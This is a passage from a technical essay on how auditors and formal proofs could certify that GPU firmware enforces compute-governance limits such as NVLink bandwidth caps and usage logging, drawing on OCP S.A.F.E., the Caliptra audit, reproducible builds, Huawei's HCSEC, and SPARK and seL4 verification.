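Take a cap that covers only NVLink and works by keeping 10 of an H100's 18 connections switched off. The reviewer's work goes roughly like this:

1. Find every piece of code that can write to the register that sets the number of active links. A text search for the register's name finds most of them. It misses code that calculates the address, copies a block of settings over many registers at once, or offers a general "write this value to that register" command for debugging.
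2. Trace each write back to whatever can trigger it, such as a driver command, a stored setting, another processor on the chip or a factory tool, and note which checks the request has to pass.
3. Check the defaults. The hardware may start with all 18 links on until the firmware turns ten off, and it may return to that state after a reset or after waking from sleep.
4. Check what happens when something goes wrong, for example when the firmware can't read a setting.
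5. Check the build options. One body of source often serves several products, and the compiler includes or leaves out whole sections depending on the options that the vendor chose.

Suppose the reviewer finds these four lines:

```
limit = read_setting(LINK_LIMIT);
if (limit < 1 || limit > 18)
    limit = 18;
write_register(ACTIVE_LINKS, limit);
```

The code reads the limit from storage, replaces an impossible value with 18, and switches on that many links. This is sensible in an ordinary product, since a corrupted setting shouldn't cripple a customer's GPU. In a capped product, anyone who can change the setting can ask for 18 links, and anyone who can corrupt it gets 18 automatically. A tester would miss the problem unless the tests included a bad setting, but a reviewer can spot it in minutes. Replacing both 18s in the code with 8 fixes it.

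For usage logging, the reviewer starts at the point where the hardware begins a job and works backwards, checking that every route to that point writes a record first. The main route probably does. Less obvious routes include a job that resumes after an interruption, a built-in self-test, and a kernel that launches other kernels by itself, which Nvidia's GPUs allow. The reviewer also checks what the firmware does if it fails to write the record. If it starts the job anyway, an operator who can fill the log's memory can run jobs without a record.

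A flaw found by reviewing source code is easy to confirm on a real chip. The conclusion that no bypass exists is weaker because it depends on the reviewer having missed nothing, and the reviewer can't reach it by reading the link code alone. Vendors write much of their firmware in C, where a mistake such as copying too many bytes into a buffer can let an attacker overwrite unrelated memory. Such a mistake anywhere in GSP-RM might let an operator write to the link register without using any of the paths the reviewer traced. Reviewing the cap therefore includes a general search for vulnerabilities in all the code that can reach the register.

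### The S.A.F.E. programme

Data-centre companies already pay for searches of this kind. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme. Bryankel (2023) explains why in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, a Microsoft blog post. Cloud companies had been hiring outside firms to audit device firmware, but normally only the company that paid for an audit saw the result. Under S.A.F.E., an approved firm reviews the vendor's firmware once and every customer can use the published findings.

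The process has five main steps, according to the OCP Security Workgroup's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), which sets out the programme's rules:

1. The vendor chooses an approved reviewer, and the two agree on a scope.
2. The reviewer checks the vendor's threat model, a document that lists what the device must protect, who might attack it and by what routes. If there isn't one, the reviewer writes it.
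3. The reviewer examines the design and the code, almost entirely by reading.
4. The vendor fixes the problems, and the reviewer tests the fixes.
5. The reviewer gives the vendor a detailed report, which usually stays confidential, and a signed short-form report for publication.

Reviews have three scopes, each adding harder attacks to the one before. Scope 1 looks for flaws within a component, such as ways around secure boot, built-in passwords, memory errors and debugging functions that the vendor forgot to remove. Scope 2 adds the boundaries between components. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe a device in which an unclear boundary let the main system and a newly developed secure area exploit each other. Scope 3 adds physical attacks. In one recent job, their firm, NCC Group, disturbed a device's main chip to make it skip its firmware checks, and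 quickly showed that such attacks were plausible. Scopes can differ within a product, for example scope 3 for the root of trust and scope 2 for everything else.

The short-form report resembles the certificate that a governance rule would need. It is a signed, machine-readable file that lists the vendor, the device, the firmware version and a hash of the firmware. If that hash matched the one in a chip's attestation report, a verifier could conclude that an outside firm had reviewed the code. Bryankel describes this combination as a way to avoid trusting a single company, and Intel planned to demonstrate it at OCP's October 2023 summit.

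In a S.A.F.E. review, the reviewer signs a summary of the scope and a list of vulnerabilities with severity scores. According to Kondziela and colleagues, the review has no pass or fail result and gives assurance only that it took place and followed a common approach. The Open Compute Project still lists a device as an "approved product" once the reviewer submits the report, which a buyer could easily mistake for a pass.

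The vendor also controls publication. As Kondziela and colleagues explain, the reviewer publishes nothing unless the vendor asks. The OCP Security Workgroup lets a vendor leave out vulnerabilities that need time to fix, typically for up to 90 days, or withhold the whole report until they are fixed. This is sensible, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but it means a missing report could indicate a bad result, a delay or no review at all. The reviewer's one way to push back is to refuse to issue a short-form report if the vendor has provided too little information.

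Few of the audit reports that companies have publicised are about accelerators. Bryankel names AMD as one of the first companies to try publishing a short-form audit, for its MI300X accelerators, but doesn't specify which of the chip's firmware the audit covered. SK hynix published one for a solid-state drive. AMI, a firmware company, published two in 2024, one for servers' startup firmware and one for their management controller.

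It matters which firmware an audit covers. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) describes three vulnerabilities in the MI300X's Satellite Management Controller, one of them rated high severity. It isn't clear whether AMD's reviewers looked at that controller, so the bulletin is not evidence that they missed anything. But a customer who knew only that "the MI300X" had been audited might have assumed that the audit covered the controller.

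S.A.F.E. originally had no list of required device features. OCP added one, called S.O.L.I.D., in January 2026. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which promotes one company's review service, accelerators must meet a baseline for all devices as well as requirements on memory and roots of trust. For example, a root of trust must measure the firmware, and the device must block a return to older versions. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether the device is still secure and why. None of the requirements the article lists concerns bandwidth or usage logs. Still, S.A.F.E. reviewers now check firmware against stated properties, so checking it against a governance property would be a smaller step than it was in 2023.

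### What 30 person-days bought for Caliptra

Most detailed S.A.F.E. reports are confidential, but NCC Group published one on Caliptra. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that designers can build into data-centre chips to check and measure the chips' firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, according to *Introduction & Importance of OCP S.A.F.E*, a brochure from IOActive, another approved reviewer.

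*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes a review of Caliptra's firmware. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on it in August and September 2023, with two more people in support. They had all the source code and could consult the hardware design. They reported 26 findings: none critical, two high, five medium, six low and 13 informational.

One of the high-severity findings involved a hashing circuit that Caliptra shares with the rest of the chip. A flaw in how Caliptra locked the circuit let a malicious component elsewhere on the chip interfere at the right moment, so that Caliptra would verify a clean firmware image but load and run a malicious one. This is especially serious for a governance certificate because, depending on which image Caliptra measured, the chip could have reported the certified hash while running different firmware.

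Another finding shows that reviewing source code alone can be misleading. Caliptra's startup code reads an important status value twice, so that an attacker who disturbs the chip during one read still has to get past the other. On a quick reading of the source, a random delay appears to come before the second read, which would make the second disturbance hard to time. The consultants found in the compiled instructions that both reads happened before the delay, a fixed number of clock cycles apart. An attacker who could disturb the first read could therefore also disturb the second.

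The consultants found that problem only during the October retest, which suggests that the first pass wasn't exhaustive. According to the report's summary, every finding was fixed by 13 October, but the table of findings lists one informational item as a risk the developers accepted.

The consultants also couldn't read all of Caliptra's firmware closely. Most of it is in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, but it contains hundreds of "unsafe" blocks in which the programmer is responsible for some of the checks that prevent these errors. The consultants didn't have time to review every block, so they prioritized those an outside attacker could reach. They found one low-impact memory error and judged the firmware's memory safety to be strong. That judgement is reasonable, but it is expert opinion based on a partial reading.

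GSP-RM is probably far bigger. The earlier rough estimate of 850,000 instructions for one chip corresponds to about 250,000 lines of source if each line compiles to three or four instructions on average. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 1,250 hours, or about 156 working days, to read them once. These figures are guesses, and they assume people reading unaided. AI models can now read code much faster, though a certifier would still have to check their conclusions.

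### From a list of flaws to "bandwidth cap enforced"

A S.A.F.E. short-form report on a capped GPU could list no vulnerabilities even if the firmware has a command that turns on all 18 links. Nvidia's engineers might have a good reason to include one, such as diagnosing faulty servers, and could restrict it to requests that Nvidia has signed. A security reviewer would check that nobody can bypass the signature check, and would otherwise treat the command as a feature. But the command matters for a governance rule because it lets Nvidia lift the cap whenever it chooses.

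One step in S.A.F.E., the "sensitive functionality review", could catch this. The reviewer describes functions that customers may want to restrict, including remote management, debugging, diagnostics and logging. However, the short-form report doesn't have to include this description, so it may appear only in the confidential report. A certificate would have to differ from S.A.F.E. in several ways.

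| | S.A.F.E. short-form report | "Bandwidth cap enforced" certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer signs | A summary of the scope and a list of vulnerabilities | A statement that the firmware meets an attached specification |
| Result | No pass or fail | Pass, fail or inconclusive |
| Main attacker | Whoever the device's threat model names | The chip's operator, who controls the host computer and the driver |
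| What it covers | The firmware behind the hash | Every firmware image, setting and fuse that can affect the links |
| Vendor-only functions | Not among the required contents | A list of all that can lift the cap, and who can use them |
| Link to the source code | Not among the required contents | The source version, the compiler and evidence that they produce the hashed binary |
| Bad news | The vendor can delay or withhold it | The certifier reports it to the regulator |

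The reviewer would also have to take on more responsibility. NCC Group's Caliptra report opens with a notice that the firm makes no warranties and doesn't guarantee that its findings will prevent future breaches. Such notices are standard, and reasonable for a search with a fixed budget. A certifier who signs "this firmware enforces the cap" makes the kind of promise that NCC Group declines to make, and will probably want more time, more money and a narrower claim.

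Reviewers could make a narrower claim, such as "We traced every write to the listed registers and found none that lets an operator exceed the limit. We did not rule out memory errors in the rest of the firmware." A regulator could use that statement, especially if someone else tested the rest of the firmware.

### Matching the source to the hash

The Caliptra report identifies the reviewed source by a release name and commit hashes, which are fingerprints of the source files at a particular moment. A chip's attestation report contains fingerprints of binaries, so checking whether the chip runs the reviewed code requires compiling the source.

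Attackers have exploited the gap between source code and shipped software. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, malware on the company's build system waited for engineers to compile its network management software, swapped in an altered source file, and then put the original back. SolarWinds signed and shipped the result. Reviewing the company's stored source would not have revealed the change.

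Compiling the reviewed source normally produces a binary whose hash differs from the certified one, even when everyone is honest. Compilers and packaging tools often insert the date, the folder name or a random identifier, and may process files in a different order each time. In a reproducible build, the vendor removes these variations by fixing the date and folder names, sorting the files, and specifying the exact version of every tool. The certifier then compiles the source on a separate machine. If the result has the certified binary's hash, 7f3a, the reviewed source does produce that binary.

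Signatures and encryption make it harder to match rebuilt firmware to the vendor's file. The vendor signs the firmware after compiling it, and the certifier can't recreate the signature without the vendor's secret key. The certifier can compare the two files without the signature, but still has to know whether the chip's measurement includes it. If it does, the certifier attaches the vendor's signature to the rebuilt file before calculating the hash. If the vendor encrypts the firmware, the certifier also needs the decryption key or a decrypted copy.

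When a build isn't reproducible, the certifier can witness it. The certifier brings a clean computer, installs the compiler from a trusted copy, loads the reviewed source, watches the build, and calculates the hash of the output before anyone can change it. This can work well for a single release. But nobody can repeat the check later, so others have to rely on the certifier's word. With a reproducible build, anyone with access to the source can repeat the check, including a second certifier chosen by a rival government.

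A general audit of the vendor's build system is weaker than either. IOActive's scope 1 work includes a review of the build environment. Such a review could uncover poor security like that at SolarWinds, but it can't show that a particular binary was built from a particular source.

### Trusting the compiler

A matching hash does not rule out a compromised compiler. If the vendor and the certifier both use a compiler that somebody has altered to insert a bypass into the firmware, they will produce the same bad binary and the hashes will match.

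Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how to hide such an alteration. His attack works like this:

1. Change the compiler's source so that it recognises the login program and adds a secret password whenever it compiles it. Anyone reading the compiler's source could see this change.
2. Add a second change, so that the compiler also recognises its own source and inserts both changes whenever it compiles itself.
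3. Compile the compiler once, then delete both changes from the source.

The compiler's source is now clean, but its binary still adds the password to the login program and copies the code that does this into every new version of the compiler. A compiler altered in the same way could recognise the firmware code that sets the link limit and add a secret number that lifts the limit. Reviewing the source of both the firmware and the compiler would not reveal the change.

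David A. Wheeler published the best-known reply in 2005 and called it diverse double-compiling. It uses a second compiler, Y, from an unrelated developer to check the suspect compiler, X.

1. Use Y to compile X's source. The result, X1, contains different instructions from X, because Y translates code in its own way, but it should behave as X's source specifies.
2. Use X1 to compile X's source again. Call the result X2.
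3. Compare X2 with the original X. If X is honest and compiled itself in the same way, the two files should be identical, because programs with the same behaviour have translated the same source.

Diverse double-compiling checks a compiler, X, by compiling its source with a second compiler, Y, using the result to compile the same source again, and comparing the final binary with X's. If the two binaries differ, either somebody has tampered with X or the build isn't reproducible. If they match, X corresponds to its source unless Y has been tampered with in the same way. Y can be slow or old, as long as it compiles X's source correctly and the same attacker hasn't altered it. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, with Intel's compiler as Y.

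The certifier can't check the firmware by compiling it with two compilers and comparing hashes, because the two binaries would differ even if neither compiler inserted malicious code. The certifier has to check the compiler first and then use it to rebuild the firmware. For a vendor's private compiler, this requires the compiler's source. Somebody still has to read that source for malicious code visible in it, and modern compilers have millions of lines. A proof that the binary matches the source, which the next section covers, can avoid relying on the compiler.

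How much effort to put into checking the compiler depends on who might cheat. A vendor that wanted to lift a bandwidth cap could leave in something that looks like an ordinary bug, which is easier than building a self-hiding compiler. But simpler attacks on developers' tools do happen. In 2015, altered copies of Apple's Xcode added malicious code to iPhone apps without their developers' knowledge. For a domestic usage-logging rule, a well-known public compiler with a verified hash is probably enough. Governments that rely on a certificate to limit each other's AI development would have more reason to ask for double-compiling.

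### Britain's ten years with Huawei's source code

The longest public attempt to match a distrusted vendor's source code to its products took place at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre opened in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei, a Chinese company, and the British government, because British phone and internet networks used a lot of Huawei equipment. Huawei owned the centre, but the centre's staff had to pass the vetting required for regular access to classified information. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the government's side of the technical work, and an oversight board published annual reports on the centre.

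The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) had unusually good access. In 2019, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei had approved the centre's new building to hold all of Huawei's source code, and that the centre could run copies of operators' networks there. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year.

It took the centre years to show that the code it read was the code in the equipment. The board called this "binary equivalence", and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) gives its history:

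- In 2011 the centre first tried to match source to binaries and couldn't. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source, for the features that British operators had bought.
- In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide the full code and build environments, and to deliver equivalence for all products. Full code appears to have arrived from 2017.
- The centre then verified equivalence for one product. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*, a report on the board's 2018 findings, quotes the NCSC's aim that all products in Britain would have "repeatable builds".
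- During 2018 Huawei provided four products for testing. The work exposed wider flaws in its build process, and the board concluded that nobody could be confident that the reviewed source was precisely what produced the binaries in British networks.
- By the end of 2019 the centre had verified equivalence for eight product builds.

Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* warned that Huawei could show the government clean source and ship a version with a backdoor. The board's reports suggest that source and binary were hard to match because builds were disorganised, records of which files went into which version were poor, and large patches differed between customers. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference caused the defects it found. Even if a vendor is honest, a messy build process can therefore prevent a certifier from matching source to binary as effectively as deception would.

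The eight verified builds were progress, because they gave the NCSC confidence that the centre had inspected the software in those products. But each one was a "bespoke project", and Huawei's normal build process still didn't routinely produce matching binaries, so the NCSC doubted that the results would last.

The following year, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) again put the number of product builds that met the standard at eight, this time for 2020. It doesn't specify whether any of them were the same as before. Huawei had promised equivalence for official releases of all carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020. No later public report from the board seems to show whether Huawei kept the promise. By the time of the 2021 report, the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027, and the board expected far fewer new products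 to reach the centre.

The NCSC's standard was also looser than a hash match. It expected the centre to be able to easily link the source to the deployed product and explain any differences. That can work when an expert examines the differences and decides they are harmless, but an attestation verifier only compares hashes and can't make that judgement. A certifier could explain every difference and then vouch for the vendor's shipped binary, but for the parts that differ, it would be relying on analysis of the binary.

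Source review was useful even before the centre had solved the matching problem. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018. In 2019 it found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband access equipment. When Huawei fixed them, Huawei also added a command that switched off the product's additional layers of protection. The NCSC attributed this to poor engineering. A certifier reviewing a bandwidth cap would look for much the same thing, a command added for convenience that turns the cap off.

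The centre also had to analyse each software version separately, and in 2019 Britain's four operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software. A certifier of GSP-RM would have the same problem with Nvidia's driver releases. The centre took about nine years to get from its first attempt to eight verified builds because it was trying to add equivalence to a build process that Huawei had designed without it. A regulator could avoid this delay by requiring a reproducible build before it accepts the first capped chip, while the vendor still needs its approval.

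## What can a formal proof guarantee about enforcement code?

A reviewer who reads all the code behind a bandwidth cap and finds no way around it may still have missed one. Formal verification replaces the reviewer's judgement with a mathematical proof that every possible run of the program meets a specification. A computer checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person who wrote it.

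Engineers usually have software do at least part of the proof. They add conditions to the code, such as "this number is never negative", and a tool turns each condition into a logical formula. A second program, called a solver, then looks for values that would make the formula false. If the solver shows that there are none, the condition always holds. If it finds some, the code may have a bug. The solver may also run out of time before it reaches an answer. For conditions that are too hard for a solver, specialists build the proof step by step in a proof assistant such as HOL4.

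Three kinds of proof matter for enforcement code:

- A proof of no run-time errors shows that the program never does something its language forbids, such as dividing by zero or writing past the end of a buffer.
- A proof of an invariant shows that a stated condition, such as "the chip has sent at most 400 GB this second", holds in every state the program can reach.
- A refinement proof shows that the program does only what a simpler model allows. A model of a capped link might have just two actions, "send a packet within the limit" and "start a new second". Firmware that refines this model has no hidden command that lifts the cap, because the model has no such action.

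### Proving a byte counter

Suppose a routine has to approve every packet before it leaves the chip, and the rule allows 400 GB in each second of the chip's clock:

```
LIMIT = 400,000,000,000

every second:
    count = 0

when a packet of n bytes is ready:
    if count + n <= LIMIT:
        count = count + n
        send the packet
    else:
        hold the packet until the next second
```

At 400 GB/s, the chip would send about 100 million 4-kilobyte packets a second. Firmware couldn't keep up, so a real chip would count in a circuit or in larger batches, but the proof would be much the same.

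Let S be the number of bytes that have actually left the chip since the current second began. S exists only in the proof, not in the program. The invariant is that count = S and S ≤ LIMIT. The proof has four steps:

1. At power-on, count and S are both zero, so the invariant holds.
2. When a new second begins, the program sets count to zero, and S is zero by definition.
3. Suppose the invariant holds and a packet passes the check. Then count and S both rise by n, so they stay equal. The check has established that the new count is at most LIMIT, so the new S is too.
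4. If a packet fails the check, neither count nor S changes.

Every run of the program is a sequence of these events, so the invariant always holds. The proof covers every possible order and size of packets, including combinations no tester would think to try.

Step 3 depends on the hardware sending exactly n bytes and on nothing else on the chip sending any. The routine must also finish with one packet before it starts another. If two processors ran it at the same moment, both could read the same count, and both packets could pass a check that only one should pass.

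### A counter that wraps

Now suppose the programmer stores count as a 32-bit number, the mistake that a stress test could expose in an earlier example. The counter returns to zero after 4,294,967,295, which it reaches in about 10.7 milliseconds at 400 GB/s. The limit is 93 times this maximum, so every packet passes the check and an H100 can use its full 900 GB/s.

The proof now fails at step 3. If count is 4,294,967,000 and the next packet has 4,096 bytes, S rises to 4,294,971,096 but count becomes 3,800. The two are no longer equal, so no tool can prove that they always are.

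A developer could truthfully report a proof that the counter has no run-time errors, even though the cap didn't work. SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada, designed so that tools can prove properties of programs written in it. In SPARK, exceeding the largest value of an ordinary signed integer is a run-time error, and the proof tool, GNATprove, has to rule it out. But SPARK also has "modular" integers, which wrap around on purpose. AdaCore's *Implementation Defined Annotations*, part of the SPARK manual, explains that GNATprove therefore doesn't check them for overflow by default. If the counter were a modular integer, it could pass the proof and still wrap around.

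Developers can prevent this in two ways. An annotation called No_Wrap_Around makes GNATprove check that a modular number never wraps, but developers have to remember to add it. Stating the invariant is more thorough. AdaCore's *SPARK Libraries* describes integers of unlimited size for use in specifications, with a function that converts modular numbers into them. An engineer can make S one of these integers and use GNATprove to prove that count equals S.

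A 64-bit counter fixes the bug if the proof also has an upper limit on n. Without one, a caller could claim that a packet had nearly 2^64 bytes, and count + n would wrap to a small number and pass the check. A reviewer might miss this, but a proof tool would not accept step 3 until someone had stated a limit on n and shown that every caller respects it.

The corrected routine still doesn't enforce the cap as defined earlier, because that cap applies to every window of time, not just to whole clock seconds. The proof is valid, but it proves a weaker property than the rule requires.

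The token bucket described earlier, with rate R and burst allowance b, meets the definition. Its invariant is that the number of tokens stays between 0 and b. In any window of length t, the chip can spend only the tokens it had at the start (at most b) plus those it gained (at most R × t), so it sends at most R × t + b bytes. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* warns that properties of a program's history over time may be hard to express in SPARK. The token bucket makes the proof easier to automate because it replaces a rule about every window with a condition on the current number of tokens.

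### What Nvidia has proved

Nvidia already uses SPARK in its GPU firmware. The fullest account is AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, a case study from around 2022. AdaCore sells the SPARK tools, so the tone is promotional, but most of the details come from named Nvidia engineers.

In late 2018 a small team at Nvidia rewrote nearly all the code of two applications from C to SPARK in three months. One was a root of trust for code on several security processors, and the other resized protected regions of memory. Nvidia began using SPARK in selected firmware in 2019, and the number of developers trained in it grew from five at the end of 2018 to more than fifty by mid-2022. The case study lists these uses:

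- checks that the GPU's firmware image is authentic and intact
- boot ROM, the unchangeable code that runs first
- secure monitor firmware
- components of an isolation kernel for an embedded operating system

AdaCore's manual divides SPARK proofs into levels. A silver proof shows that the code has no run-time errors, a gold proof also shows that important invariants hold, and a platinum proof shows that the code fully meets its functional requirements. AdaCore recommends silver as the default for critical software and says that platinum is seldom practical because of its cost. A proof that firmware enforces a bandwidth cap would need to be at least gold.

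Most of Nvidia's work seems to be at the silver level. The case study says its targets tend to be small bodies of code that benefit from the absence of run-time errors and, "in some cases", from proofs of what the code does. One such case is the isolation kernel, whose architect, Cameron Buschardt, needed a refinement proof, which shows that the critical parts behave identically to a model. Conference Intel's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?*, a summary of a 2025 talk by two Nvidia engineers, goes further and calls the whole separation kernel formally verified. The case study's wording, "formally verified components", is narrower and closer to the source, although Nvidia may have proved more since 2022.

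A silver proof rules out memory errors in the code it covers, so a certifier doesn't have to search the source for them. James Xu, who manages GPU software security at Nvidia, estimates in the case study that about 70 percent of common vulnerabilities can't occur in SPARK. He says Nvidia can tell auditors that they don't need to read the code line by line for misused pointers and similar errors. That is reasonable for pointers, but auditors would still need to check whether the code enforces a governance rule, since a command that switches on all 18 links isn't a run-time error. Xu's colleague says the code has no overflows, but that claim covers wrapping integers only where the engineers asked the tool to check them.

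Much of the firmware is still in other languages, and SPARK code can call functions written in C or assembly. In AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), Nvidia's Marko Mitic says that GNATprove proves that the SPARK code calls the C function correctly, but engineers have to test whether the C function does what it should. Suppose proved SPARK code passes the number 8 to a C function that sets the number of active links. The proof establishes that the number passed is always 8, but not that the C function writes it to the right register.

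Nvidia's published SPARK process for car software is stricter and excludes any unit of code that mixes Ada with C or assembly. Nothing in it indicates that the GPU firmware teams follow the same rule.

None of these accounts lists GSP-RM, the large program with access to the whole GPU, among the parts written in SPARK. The separation kernel might still help, because it divides the software on one control processor into partitions that can't interfere with each other. According to Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025), a report of the same talk, each partition has its own signed configuration and boundaries that the hardware enforces. If the cap's code had its own partition, and only that partition could write to the link registers, a certifier could prove only a few hundred lines and the kernel beneath them. Nvidia hasn't said publicly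 whether GSP-RM runs in such a partition or whether the hardware can reserve the link registers for one partition.

### Intel's test of proof tools on real firmware

SPARK works best for code that engineers write with proof in mind. Most existing firmware is in C, so a certifier would prefer tools that can prove properties of unmodified C code. Researchers at Intel, LMU Munich and National Taiwan University tested how well such tools work on the Intel TDX Module, firmware that isolates virtual machines from the operator of the server. The module accepts commands from software that may be hostile, as GSP-RM does, but it is open source and GSP-RM is not.

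Beyer, Chien and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, selected 22 of the module's 108 commands and derived 418 tasks from them. Each task is a small C program that sets up the firmware's state, calls one command and checks a condition. For example, if the caller supplies an invalid address, the command must return the correct error code. The team gave six well-known tools an hour of processor time and 30 GB of memory for each task.

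At least one tool solved 245 of the 418 tasks, or 59 percent. KLEE solved 237 and CBMC 117, while three of the six tools solved none. Some tasks involved only checking whether a run could reach a certain point in the code, so 59 percent isn't the share of security properties that the tools proved.

Most of the failures had mundane causes. Firmware often stores several kinds of data in the same memory and reads them back in different ways, and one tool couldn't parse this in any of the 418 tasks. Firmware also specifies exactly how the compiler should arrange data in memory, which several tools handled incorrectly. Because firmware runs without an operating system, it has its own versions of standard functions, partly written in assembly, which the tools didn't recognise. Tool makers can fix these problems, and *From Benchmarks to Proofs* (Huang, 2026), an Intel post about the work, reports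 that several are doing so.

How the team set up each task greatly affected the results. The tools solved 41 tasks using a generic method of filling memory with arbitrary values, and 245 using their own built-in methods. In another case, a task that no tool could solve within an hour took seconds once code irrelevant to the property was removed.

A tool also has to suit the code. ESBMC, one of the six, crashed on 264 of the Intel tasks. But *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that it found places where comparable Arm firmware didn't meet its specification, even though others had already applied formal methods to that firmware. Certifiers therefore have good reason to use more than one tool.

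The Intel team's tools assumed that the special hardware operations used by the firmware could return any value. A property that holds under this assumption also holds on the real chip, and this was enough for most of the team's properties, which concerned error codes and registers that a command mustn't change. The approach wouldn't work for a bandwidth cap, which is a claim about what the hardware does. If writing 8 to the link register could have any effect, no tool could prove that the chip stays below 400 GB/s, so the certifier needs an accurate model of the links.

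### Proofs about sequences of commands

The Intel study checked one command at a time, but an operator can send commands in any order. Huang describes parallel work with Princeton University on eight command sequences, such as the steps for setting up a virtual machine, which use 25 commands in total. When the researchers gave the tools all the code for a sequence at once, every check ran past a two-hour limit. They instead proved that each command matches a short summary of what it requires and guarantees, then checked the sequences using only the summaries. All eight proofs succeeded.

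The same idea could establish whether any sequence of GSP-RM's 1,588 known command types lifts the cap, which testing can't settle. For each command type, a certifier would prove that if the cap is in force before the command runs, it is in force afterwards. By induction, no sequence of these commands, however long, could then lift it. That takes 1,588 proofs, far fewer than the tests needed just to try every pair of commands.

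The Intel study took ten to twelve person-months for 22 commands, or about half a person-month per command. At that rate, 1,588 commands would take about 66 person-years. This rough estimate may be too high, because much of the Intel effort went into reusable tools and models, and many GSP-RM commands probably have nothing to do with the links. But the Intel tools left two-fifths of their tasks unsolved, and a certifier would need all of them solved.

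### Proofs that reach the machine code or the circuit

A proof about source code leaves open whether the compiler translated it correctly. Some teams have closed that gap for small systems.

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs on the same processor apart. For the RISC-V family of processors, its developers first proved that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification requires. They then proved that the machine code behaves as the C code does, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Finally, they proved that the specification prevents an application from changing data without authorisation. Together, the three proofs show that the binary enforces the rule. A governance certificate would need the same chain, with "the links carry at most R × t + b bytes" in place of the rule about data.

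The original seL4 proof, published in 2009 for an Arm processor, covered about 8,700 lines of C. It ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, including building tools. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the startup code and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

Large companies have since begun to use such proofs in their own products. According to the announcement *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Amazon's cloud division has verified a hypervisor, the program that separates customers' virtual machines, for its Graviton5 servers. Its engineers wrote the hypervisor in a restricted form of the Rust language they designed to be easy to reason about. They proved that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of another unchanged. They also proved that the hypervisor's locks work correctly, which matters because several processors run the code at once,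 as in the two-packet problem with the byte counter.

Other projects have extended proofs to hardware. VRASED (2019), an attestation design for very simple microcontrollers, adds a small circuit that monitors the processor and resets it if software tries to misuse the secret key. Its developers proved properties of that circuit. A bandwidth cap could use a similar circuit to monitor the link registers.

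Parfait (2024) covers entire hardware security modules, small devices that store secret keys and use them on request. For one that signs certificates, it proves that 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of circuit description together reveal nothing beyond what a 40-line specification allows. This is probably the best existing model for a certified cap, because the proof connects a readable specification to the circuit's behaviour in each clock cycle. But the device does one simple job on one small processor, and the proof used the full circuit design, which Nvidia doesn't publish for its GPUs.

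### What the proofs take for granted

Every proof about software relies on a model of the hardware. If the real chip behaves differently from the model, the proof doesn't apply to it, as several teams have found in practice.

*Secure System Virtualization* (Nemati, 2017) describes a separation kernel for Arm processors with proofs that reach down to machine code. The processor model left out caches, the small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. Nemati and colleagues then found an attack that used the caches to break the isolation between programs. The proof was correct, but only for a processor without caches. The team designed countermeasures and added data caches to the model so that the proofs would apply again.

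Sometimes the processor itself has a bug. *How Secure Are Commercial RISC-V CPUs?*, a FOSDEM talk summary, describes GhostWrite, a flaw in a commercial RISC-V processor that lets an ordinary program write directly to physical memory. Even a perfect proof of isolation in the kernel would not guarantee isolation on that chip. The researchers found the flaw by running the same instructions on eight processors from three vendors and comparing the results.

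*When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (Moy, 2021) describes how Nvidia's security researchers attacked firmware that colleagues had written in SPARK and proved free of run-time errors. They found a weakness in the RISC-V specification itself and exploited it by physically disturbing the chip. Moy, who works for AdaCore, presents this as a success for SPARK, which is partly fair because the attackers had to look below the software. It also shows that a determined attacker will target whatever the proof assumes. Moy notes that GNATprove doesn't check timing or whether a program runs out of memory. A byte counter depends on timing because it needs a clock.

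SPARK lets an engineer mark a failed check as a false alarm, with a reason, or skip the proof of a whole routine. Both are sometimes sensible, but a certifier has to read every such exception because one of them could hide the wrapping counter.

An insider with Nvidia's source code and hardware design could investigate most of these assumptions. An outsider can check far fewer:

| What a proof of the cap assumes | How it could be false | Can an outsider check it on an Nvidia GPU? |
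|---|---|---|
| The control processor follows its published rules | A design flaw lets one program overwrite another's memory | Hardly. The chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so outsiders can't run test programs on its control processors. |
| The link register does what the model states | A second, undocumented register also switches links on | Only in part. Experiments can confirm what one register does, but can't easily show that no other register affects the links. |
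| No other processor on the chip interferes | One of the other control processors can write to the link register | No. This needs Nvidia's internal map of which processor can reach which register. |
| The compiler translated the code correctly | A compiler bug removes the check | Not without the source. A proof about the binary avoids this assumption. |
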